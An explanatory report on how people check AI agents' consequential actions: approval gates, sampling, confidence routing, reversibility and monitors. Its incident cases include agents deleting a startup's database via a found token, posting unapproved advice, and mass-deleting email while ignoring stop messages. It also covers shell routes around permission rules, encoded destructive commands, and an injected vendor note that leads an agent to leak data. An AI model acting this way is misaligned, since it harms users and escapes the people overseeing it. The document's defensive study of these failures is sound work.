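# Human approval before action, sampling review and confidence routing for consequential AI agent actions

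## Three ways for a person to check an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. A chatbot can explain a supplier's invoice, but an agent can also look up the order, pay the bill and file the receipt. Companies now use agents to change live software, answer customers, update databases and move money, and some of these actions do real damage when they are wrong. People check agents' actions in three main ways: approving high-stakes actions before they run, reviewing a random sample afterwards, or reviewing only the actions to which the model assigns low confidence.

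Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used two. *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own work by planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The second definition is broader, since it also covers a system that follows a fixed script, and it is more useful here because a wrong payment costs the same regardless of who or what planned the steps that led to it.

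### From proposal to effect

A tool call is one request by an agent to a program or service, such as a request to run a command or send an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the language model inside the agent only produces the structured request, and other software carries it out.

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice for $4,200. The company's application sends the model the instruction, a list of the available tools and the required format for each tool's inputs. The model returns the name of the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. No money moves until the application passes these details to the bank. The application then returns the bank's reply to the model, which uses it to produce the next request. The loop usually ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call.

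With approval before execution, a person reviews an action the model has requested before the system carries it out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's agent-building toolkit. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending request and a saved state. After someone approves or rejects the request, the run resumes from where it stopped. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) uses the term "review episode" for much the same sequence, in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and resumes.

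The pause for approval can be long. In an example from *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, an expense payment waits up to seven days for a decision. Other sample code in the guide sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. Cloudflare also advises developers to show the approver every argument of the call, such as a payment's account number and amount, and to log who decided, when and why.

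A company that uses an agent cannot always hold a tool call for approval before it runs. Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search and one form of code execution, and the company's application usually receives the request and the result together. When that happens, the company must decide in advance whether to enable the tool.

Once the bank has accepted the payment, approval is no longer possible. A reviewer can still read the log, notice that the account number was wrong and try to get the money back.

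### When the person looks, and at what

The three patterns differ in whether the person looks at an action before or after it runs, and in what determines which actions the person sees.

| Pattern | When the person looks | What selects the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action approval | Before the action runs | A rule about stakes |
| Sampling review | After the action has run | Chance |
| Confidence routing | Before the action runs | The model's stated confidence |

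Under pre-action approval, the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. The rule for when to wait may be based on the type of action or an amount. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a set sum. The rule is meant to cover consequential actions, which are those that, if wrong, would cause harm that is large, hard to undo or borne by others.

In sampling review, actions run without waiting for approval, and a person later examines a random share of them. If the share is 5%, a $40 payment and a $40,000 payment are equally likely to be inspected. Random selection prevents anyone's prior opinion about where the errors are, including the agent's, from affecting which actions are reviewed, though it can seem wasteful to check small payments at the same rate as large ones.

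In confidence routing, the model outputs a probability that its action is right. Actions above a set confidence run without review, and the rest go to a person. How well this works depends on the score's calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of actions that turn out right, and its discrimination, which is how well it ranks right actions above wrong ones.

Random sampling and confidence routing both predate agents. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built a service that sends the outputs of machine-learning models, such as text extracted from a scanned mortgage form, to human reviewers. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes review of either low-confidence predictions or random samples. AWS presents the confidence threshold as a way to balance accuracy against cost, and the random percentage as a way to audit the model. (The service closed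 to new customers on July 30, 2026.) The timing of review matters more for agents, because an action such as a payment takes effect when it runs, while extracted text has no effect until someone uses it.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, also lists three common patterns but divides them differently: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation when a risk signal appears. It doesn't specify which results a person reviews after execution. Its risk signals include sensitive data and irreversible operations as well as low confidence, so escalation can depend on either the stakes of an action or the model's confidence. These two rules need to be separated because a stakes rule fails when it is badly drawn, while a confidence rule fails when the model is wrong but highly confident.

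Real systems often run the two together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a decision rule with three conditions, any one of which sends the action to a person:

- the estimated probability of success is below a threshold;
- the action belongs to a list of irreversible actions;
- the cost exceeds the amount that the agent may spend on its own.

With a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a spending limit of $500, a refundable hotel booking for $300 goes ahead if the model's confidence is 0.95 and waits for a person if it is 0.7. A booking for $800 waits at any confidence. The rule joins its conditions with "or", so high-stakes actions go to a person even when the model's confidence is high. However, the rule includes no random sampling, so it never sends a person a wrong action that is cheap, reversible and made with high confidence.

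Other pairings are possible. An auditor might review every payment above $10,000 after it is made, or a system might hold a random few for review before they go through. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests that the software coordinating an agent can also trigger a review when costs accumulate or behavior looks unusual.

Usage figures rarely reflect these distinctions. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way". Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see any downstream review by customers. Even if the 73% estimate is accurate, it is weak evidence of protection, since someone who approves every payment and someone who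 occasionally corrects the agent's instructions could both count as "in the loop".

### Stop buttons and sandboxes

Two further safeguards often appear in the same settings menu as approvals, and they work differently.

In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it, but the agent doesn't wait for permission to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, lists approval requirements, execution monitoring and emergency stops separately. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly distinguish a user who is an "approver" from an "observer", who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. They treat the choice between these roles as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

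People seem to replace some individual approvals with interruptions. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users let more actions run without individual approval but interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting an agent only prevents its later actions, so it works well when the agent spends half an hour on the wrong approach but badly when a payment clears in two seconds.

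A hard technical limit needs no human judgment at the moment of action. The usual example is a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a program can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to its coding agent Codex, separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a user's own computer can write only within its working folder and has no network access. A user can switch off every approval prompt and keep the sandbox. The two also interact: with the standard settings, Codex requests approval when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, so each approval opens a small hole in the limit. (The user can also hand these requests to an automated checker, a separate model that judges the proposed action.)

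Payments can have hard limits too. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorized terms, which should keep the transfer under the ceiling even if the agent is confused or manipulated. But the ceiling does not stop a payment of the wrong amount if the total stays below it. Catching that error requires checking individual payments.

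### Counting catches, misses and false alarms

A person who reviews an agent's action may not notice what is wrong with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a person oversee an agent does not guarantee reliable oversight. Measuring how reliable a check is requires a few counts.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a week and 20 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of all actions that are wrong or dangerous, is 4%. Some selection rule puts 100 of the 500 before a reviewer, and 10 of those 100 are wrong. The reviewer's decisions come out like this:

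| | Reviewer stops or flags it | Reviewer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong actions | 8 catches | 2 missed dangers |
| 90 sound actions | 9 false alarms | 81 correct passes |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or flags. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A missed danger is a wrong action that the reviewer saw and let pass. A false alarm is a sound action that the reviewer stopped or flagged. The false alarm rate here is 9 out of 90, or 10%.

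The agent made 20 errors, and the selection rule sent 10 of them to the reviewer, who caught 8. The reviewer's catch rate was therefore 80%, but the share of all errors caught was only 40%, which is the share sent to the reviewer (50%) multiplied by the catch rate. A better selection rule would increase the share of errors sent but not the catch rate, which depends on the reviewer. Catching an error before execution prevents the harm, while catching it afterwards reveals the harm and may allow someone to repair it.

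The base rate affects how often reviewers find that their objections were right. In the example, the reviewer objects 17 times and is right 8 times, or nearly half. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, checks 1,000 actions of which 10 are wrong, the reviewer still catches 8 but raises 99 false alarms among the 990 sound actions. Only about one objection in thirteen is then correct.

### A payment workload

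An invented example with simple numbers makes the three patterns easier to compare. A company's agent makes 1,000 payments a month. Ten of them are wrong, so the base rate is 1%. Each wrong payment loses the company $5,000 on average, so it loses $50,000 a month if nobody checks the payments. A person takes three minutes to review a payment, which costs $3 at $60 an hour.

The 100 largest payments account for $35,000 of the expected monthly loss, or 70%, and the remaining 900 account for $15,000. Expected loss is the amount the company should anticipate losing before it knows which payments are wrong. This split could happen even if the agent makes no more mistakes with large payments than with small ones. If 1% of payments were wrong at every size, a typical month would include one wrong payment among the 100 largest, with an average loss of $35,000, and nine among the other 900, with an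 average loss of about $1,700 each.

These figures don't show what share of errors the reviewer catches, how much of a lost payment the company can recover, or whether the agent's stated confidence is lower on the ten wrong payments than on the 990 correct ones.

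## Which actions count as consequential

The company in the example above can rank payments by amount. Most agent actions, such as deleting a folder, changing a setting or replying to a customer, have no amount to rank by. Companies and researchers mostly sort these actions by whether someone can undo them, how much harm they could do, whether they affect other people, how sensitive the data is, and whether the user asked for them. Using any one of these criteria alone misclassifies some actions.

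### Undoing an action

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had backups, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the founder's complaint that they sat on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command wiped both. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is a little different: the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, and Railway later recovered the data. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The agent used another route, where deletion took effect at once. (Railway has since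 added the delay there too.)

A backup alone does not make a deletion reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. PocketOS got its deleted data back, but the deletion fails the second condition because the startup needed Railway's help.

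Restoring an old state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the system restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

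The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Undoing an action only helps if someone notices the error before other people rely on the change. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an agent to analyze a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Deleting a forum post takes seconds, but an employee had already followed the agent's wrong advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to view, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta said that nobody mishandled user data.

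Many actions fall between restorable and permanent. A refund doesn't erase a purchase, but it may leave everyone about as well off. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable if a known further step can reach an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state at a bounded cost. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensating steps in agents to database design, where software runs these steps in reverse order after a failure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or when compensation is prohibitively costly, so whether an action is irreversible can depend on how much the company is willing to pay.

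### How much harm, and to whom

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test of whether an action is consequential. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reasonably rates a draft email as fully reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse, but few companies want a person to approve every routine acknowledgement. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore sort actions by both reversibility and impact. They warn that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

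A limit on the size of each action doesn't catch small actions that add up to a large loss. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $500, and a faulty loop makes its agent pay a supplier $40 a thousand times. Every payment passes, and the company loses $40,000. A second limit of $2,000 a month per supplier would stop the agent at the 51st payment. If the thousand payments went to a thousand suppliers, that limit would fail as well, so the company also needs a limit on total payments. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy includes a similar limit, a pre-approved budget within which compensable actions can run without an approval prompt.

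Harm to other people deserves separate treatment because the person who approves an action may not be the one who suffers from it. A user can reasonably risk their own files, but not a customer's. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions partly by whether the effect stays within the user's own objects or reaches another party, an outside address or shared state. It also considers whether an action gives someone standing access, which is useful because revoking access, though easy, does not retrieve whatever that person has already copied. Effects on other people also need a minimum size to count, since otherwise every calendar invitation would qualify.

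### Sensitive data

Reading a bank statement changes nothing, so none of the tests above would count it as consequential. For this reason, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) labels the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action. But a rule that stopped every sensitive read would make an email assistant almost useless, since any inbox contains private messages. Much of the danger comes later, when the data is sent elsewhere.

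Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Once an agent has read data, their software's "session guard" requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed this rule, with an empty list, on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of them, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine pauses, bringing the total to 1,904.

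All 11 extra catches came from treating web page requests as possible leaks, which makes sense because a web address can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these requests as ordinary reads, the number of catches fell back to 18. The replay also could not show whether a person would have refused the actions.

### What the user asked for

The PocketOS agent deleted a database without being asked to. According to Abdelwahab, it chose deletion as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorized.

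*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how much it matters to people and models whether the user requested an action. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, most of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, an agent makes the same calendar edit in both scenarios, but the user asked it to move a meeting in one and only to review the calendar for conflicts in the other. Three computer science students judged whether the agent should act. When the user had requested the action, 80.6% of their votes were for acting. When the user had not, 52.8% still were, and a majority favored acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. The ten models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the action was unrequested, much more than the students' did.

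Three students are a small sample, but their tolerance seems reasonable. An unrequested calendar edit may be trivial, and a payment the user requested can still go to the wrong account. Authorization therefore works better for adjusting the approval threshold than for defining "consequential". An unrequested action should need approval at a lower level of harm than a requested one.

### Why a list of tools is not enough

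The simplest way to apply these criteria is a list that marks each tool as "allow" or "ask", but the same tool can be low-stakes or high-stakes depending on its arguments. In another of Pochampally's pairs, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

Lists of dangerous words have similar problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) collects 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted toward hard cases. One is `rm -rf node_modules`. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, but `node_modules` normally holds downloaded packages that a developer can install again. The collection also includes the reverse case, a destructive `rm -rf` command encoded so that the familiar words don't appear.

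The effects of some commands are hard to predict from their text. `npm test` runs whatever command a JavaScript project's `package.json` file lists for testing. If an agent or an attacker has changed that line, `npm test` could delete a folder or upload a password. Turan's ambiguous cases include editing `package.json` and installing a package with `npm install`. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that it may call a function that does more. They recommend lowering a call's rating only when it matches a narrow form known to be safe, and they treat unrecognized calls as irreversible.

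Pochampally shows how a crude rule can look better than it is. A keyword rule, written as a deliberate counterexample with knowledge of the benchmark, agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. However, its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature.

Tool developers can supply their own labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". Its documentation describes them as hints, which software must not trust unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own five classes and compared the results with the labels in their registry of tools. The two sets differed for 118 of 481 tools, and for 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the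 registry required. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the registry's labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched.

Even the full arguments may not be enough to judge an action. In an example from *SEAM* (2026), an agent is on the last page of an MRI booking and has only to click "confirm", but the patient has a pacemaker, which makes the scan dangerous. The researchers paused runs of a DeepSeek model at this kind of page and asked it whether the action should go ahead. The model answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the record it was looking at, but in only 2–14% when the fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier.

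### Permitted steps, forbidden result

An agent's actions can combine to cause harm even when no single step breaks a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would disclose the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

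Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests, including cases like this one. One group saw only a short description of the action and approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%). Another group saw the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 39 (32.5%). A third group saw the same facts arranged around one sentence that stated the consequence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approved 29 (24.2%). The study is too small to establish that the sentence helped. After adjustment, the third group's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower than the second's, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

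The researchers also built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from. At 80 test points where the violation depended on earlier steps, it caught 69. Without its memory of those steps it caught only 16, which suggests that checking each action by itself misses most such violations. When the monitor could block actions, one small model's unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs, while harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The attacks were scripted, however, and the monitor needs a complete record; with parts missing, it caught 51 of the 80.

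### How consistently people and models label stakes

Yan tested whether a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, could sort tools by their consequences. Yan gave the model each tool's name, description and input format, and it assigned labels such as "delete", "send" or "spend". Three people had independently labeled the same 120 tools, which Yan chose to include many ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. With the model's labels, these rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

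Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised needless prompts from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yan also ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. An ordinary set of tools would probably produce fewer errors, but the model labeled tools rather than individual calls, so a $5 payment and a $50,000 payment would get the same label. The 14% does not include mistakes this causes.

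Turan looked at a different problem, whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. Three reviewers labeled each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of reviewers agrees beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average share of reviewer pairs who give an item the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected if reviewers assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it appears overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the three labels were equally common, Pₑ would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed 68% of the time.

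Turan's reviewers were three personas simulated by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of this disagreement arose because the personas were designed to have different attitudes to risk, so the agreement figure of 0.52 is not an estimate of how much human reviewers would agree.

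Yan's three human annotators agreed closely on what tools do (kappa .88, Krippendorff's alpha .89). Pochampally's three students agreed much less on whether an agent should act or hold back (alpha .543). The comparison is rough because the materials differed, but it suggests that people find it easier to agree on an action's effects than on whether those effects justify an interruption.

### A rule for selecting actions

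A company can settle the harder question in advance by writing down its limits, so that only the effects need to be determined at each call. Written rules also help models choose between acting and asking. Pochampally found that three models with an explicit policy chose correctly at least 97% of the time, although the cases were simple and synthetic.

For the payment agent, a workable rule might require approval for:

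- a payment above a set amount, or one that takes the total for a supplier or for the month above its own limit;
- a change to a supplier's bank details or to anyone's access rights;
- a message or upload to an unapproved destination after the agent has read financial records, or to any destination if it contains data that the user said to withhold;
- a deletion, unless the company has tested that the agent's own account can restore the data without erasing later work;
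- an action that the user did not request, at a lower limit than for requested ones;
- a command whose effects the software cannot determine.

The software has to apply this rule to the actual arguments. It also has to keep a record of earlier steps, because a single request doesn't include running totals or the origin of an attachment. The last item could produce the most approval prompts for a coding agent, unless the agent runs such commands in a sandbox.

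## What approval before execution depends on

The case for pre-action approval rests on six premises:

1. Every consequential action reaches the gate, the point at which it waits for a decision.
2. Software enforces the gate, so the wait does not rest on an instruction that the model may ignore.
3. The action that runs is exactly the one that the person approved.
4. The reviewer can see what the action will do.
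5. The reviewer pays attention.
6. The delay is affordable.

If any of the first five premises fails, a wrong action can get through even though the approval setting is on. Experiments on people can test whether reviewers pay attention, while the other premises depend mostly on how companies build and configure the software. When the delay becomes too burdensome, someone usually turns the approval requirement off.

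### Routes around the gate

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents in 13 products misusing their access to files. Most are bug reports on GitHub. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The collection excludes cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. It shows how approval fails but not how often, since few people file a report when an approval prompt stops a bad deletion.

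In 77 of the reports, the agent could use its shell to bypass the product's rules. A coding agent usually has built-in tools for reading and editing files, and the product can check each call to them. It also has a shell, which runs any text command. If a user blocks the built-in tool from opening a file, the agent can still print the file's contents with the shell command `cat`.

Products try to close this gap with filters that look for dangerous commands. Codex's default filter has 120 rules and 4,700 lines of code. But a filter meant to stop deletion has to recognize `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways of doing the same thing, and filters that missed the real effect of a command were a factor in 52 reports. Claude Code has a special check for `rm` commands aimed at places such as the user's home folder, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands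 and shouldn't be treated as a replacement for a sandbox.

An approval gate is harder to avoid when every route to the action passes through it. For files, the gate can sit in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that handles every read and write. For payments, it can sit in the service that connects to the bank, provided the agent has no password or token for contacting the bank directly. The PocketOS agent got past the 48-hour delay on Railway's dashboard because it had found a token that let it contact Railway directly.

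### Instructions and enforced gates

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab (Krebs on Security, 2026), let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

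Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept executing commands until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails and describes the agent as ignoring Yue's rule. Yue's explanation is that the rule was no longer in the agent's context. A more obedient model would fix the problem if the agent had ignored the rule, but not if it had lost it. Lost context doesn't obviously explain why the stop messages failed, though, because they were at most a few minutes old.

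Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports of failures like hers, in which a model didn't follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and the instruction had dropped out of the conversation in 28. Some reports were counted under both.

Developers can also train a model to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Even at 99.9%, an agent that sent 10,000 high-stakes messages would send about ten without asking. These rates may also not hold outside the test conditions, since Yue's instruction had worked in her test as well.

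An enforced gate doesn't depend on the model's memory, because software outside the model holds the call until someone answers. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the product's automated checker treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading code. But the checker looks for the sentence in the conversation each time, so compaction can remove this protection too. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule to the settings, which compaction doesn't affect. Like any text filter, a deny rule that matches the text of a command can still miss the same action written differently.

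Yan built a gate of this kind as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against the user's rules before passing it on. If no rule applies, or the model that labels the tools fails to return a usable answer, the proxy asks the user instead of letting the call through. A mislabeled tool can still get past the rules. A simpler measure, a mailbox connection that could read messages but not delete them, would have been enough for Yue.

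### What was approved and what runs

Suppose a manager approves a $4,200 payment on Tuesday. The request names the supplier, and the payment tool looks up the supplier's account number when the payment runs on Thursday. If someone changes the account number on Wednesday, the approved payment goes to an account the manager never saw.

To prevent this, the software can store the account number with the approval, compare it with the one about to be used, and ask again if they differ. Claude Code has a similar protection for actions that its automated checker reviews. If a user's add-on script changes an action's input after the review, Claude Code can deny the action. But comparing the inputs isn't always enough. A person may approve `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script, and the agent may edit the script before the command runs. The command itself hasn't changed, so the approval record would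 also need a fingerprint of the file.

Some approval prompts invite the user to approve more than the action on the screen. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for a small text replacement in a single file, which includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Because `sed -i` is a general command for changing files, a user who picks that option to get past one harmless edit gives up the chance to review later `sed -i` edits. Anthropic treats approvals that users give Claude Code in conversation more narrowly. To clear a blocked force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, the user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action.

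Binding an approval to an action is harder when one company handles the approval and another handles the action. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes a scheme for shopping agents in which the agent's provider digitally signs a record of what the user has allowed, and the retailer checks each purchase against it. If the user had banned purchases, the retailer would refuse the sale even if the agent had wider access to the user's account. An agent that delegated the job to another agent could not give it more authority than it had itself. The scheme protects the user only if the retailer makes the check.

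### Seeing a command and seeing its effect

The amount and destination account in a payment call almost fully describe its effect, but the text of a shell command often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, the effect of `npm test` depends on a line in another file.

In Zhong and colleagues' collection, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. Automatic approval skips the prompt, so better prompts would have helped in those cases only if they had persuaded people to keep approving actions manually. The researchers think this is possible because they attribute much of the automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

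An approval prompt can be uninformative because it is too long or too short. In the Codex example, the user asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the old and new words. It could have shown the one-word change in a single line. The command `python3 setup.py` is too short to be informative, since it looks routine but may run any code.

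Zhong and colleagues also describe `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a program written in Rust. If an outside package that the program uses is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and change the user's shell settings. The approval prompt shows only `cargo build`, so even someone who reads it carefully will see nothing wrong and approve it.

Software often can't work out such effects from a command's text, but it can run the command and hold back the results. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that does this. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original untouched, but the agent sees the disk as though the change were real. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent has changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can't make that decision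 itself. Approval still comes before any lasting effect, but the user now reviews the results of the command rather than a request to run it.

The researchers tried this on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command has changed, and in 8 of the tasks the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, so the user's final review was the only protection left. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with the usual setup, and interrupted the user less.

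This method works for changes to files. It can't take back a secret that a program has already read, so YoloFS prompts for approval before the agent opens sensitive locations. It also can't hold back an email or a bank transfer. For those, the company would need a preview from the service that carries out the action.

### What practitioners look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who build software handle permission requests from their agents. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, half in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. They based a survey on the answers, and 115 practitioners completed it, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums. They reported their own behavior,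 and nobody checked it against logs, so the figures for careful reading are probably too high.

Even so, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, 31.8% check which file the request names, and 20.6% approve by default. Most respondents look more closely at some requests: 76.6% do so when the request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when it is unexpected. These habits are sensible but depend on what the request shows. A malicious `cargo build` is an expected command with no mention of deletion or privileges, so neither habit would help.

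Many respondents also seem unsure what happens after they approve. Of the 115, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behavior, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action and got a different result from the one they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

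In the survey, people wanted a firm limit instead of a prompt for some actions. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator access (56.1%), while only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether. The lower figure for deletion makes sense if people expect to recover deleted files. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in the prompt whether an action can be undone and how.

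### Where products ask for confirmation

OpenAI's 2025 system card divides risky actions by how much the user has to be involved. The agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or email service where the user is logged in, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some tasks, including transfers between financial accounts.

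An agent trained to refuse a task doesn't need a reviewer to stop it, but the training doesn't always work. In OpenAI's test, the agent refused 89.0% of the high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for one version of Operator, its predecessor. A company that never wants an agent to transfer money should therefore also withhold the access it would need to do so.

OpenAI's help page for the agent still lists confirmations, watch mode and refusals. For apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as email or file storage, the company now offers a choice of settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four:

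- always ask, even before reading;
- allow reading, but ask before making changes;
- allow low-risk actions;
- allow all supported actions.

The general settings menus leave out the fourth option, though it may be available for an individual app. Under the third option, OpenAI's software determines which actions count as low-risk. For a higher-risk action, such as a purchase or a change to sharing settings, it may prompt the user for approval or deny the action without a prompt. Automatic denial protects a user who would have clicked "allow" without reading, but it also blocks some actions that the user wanted.

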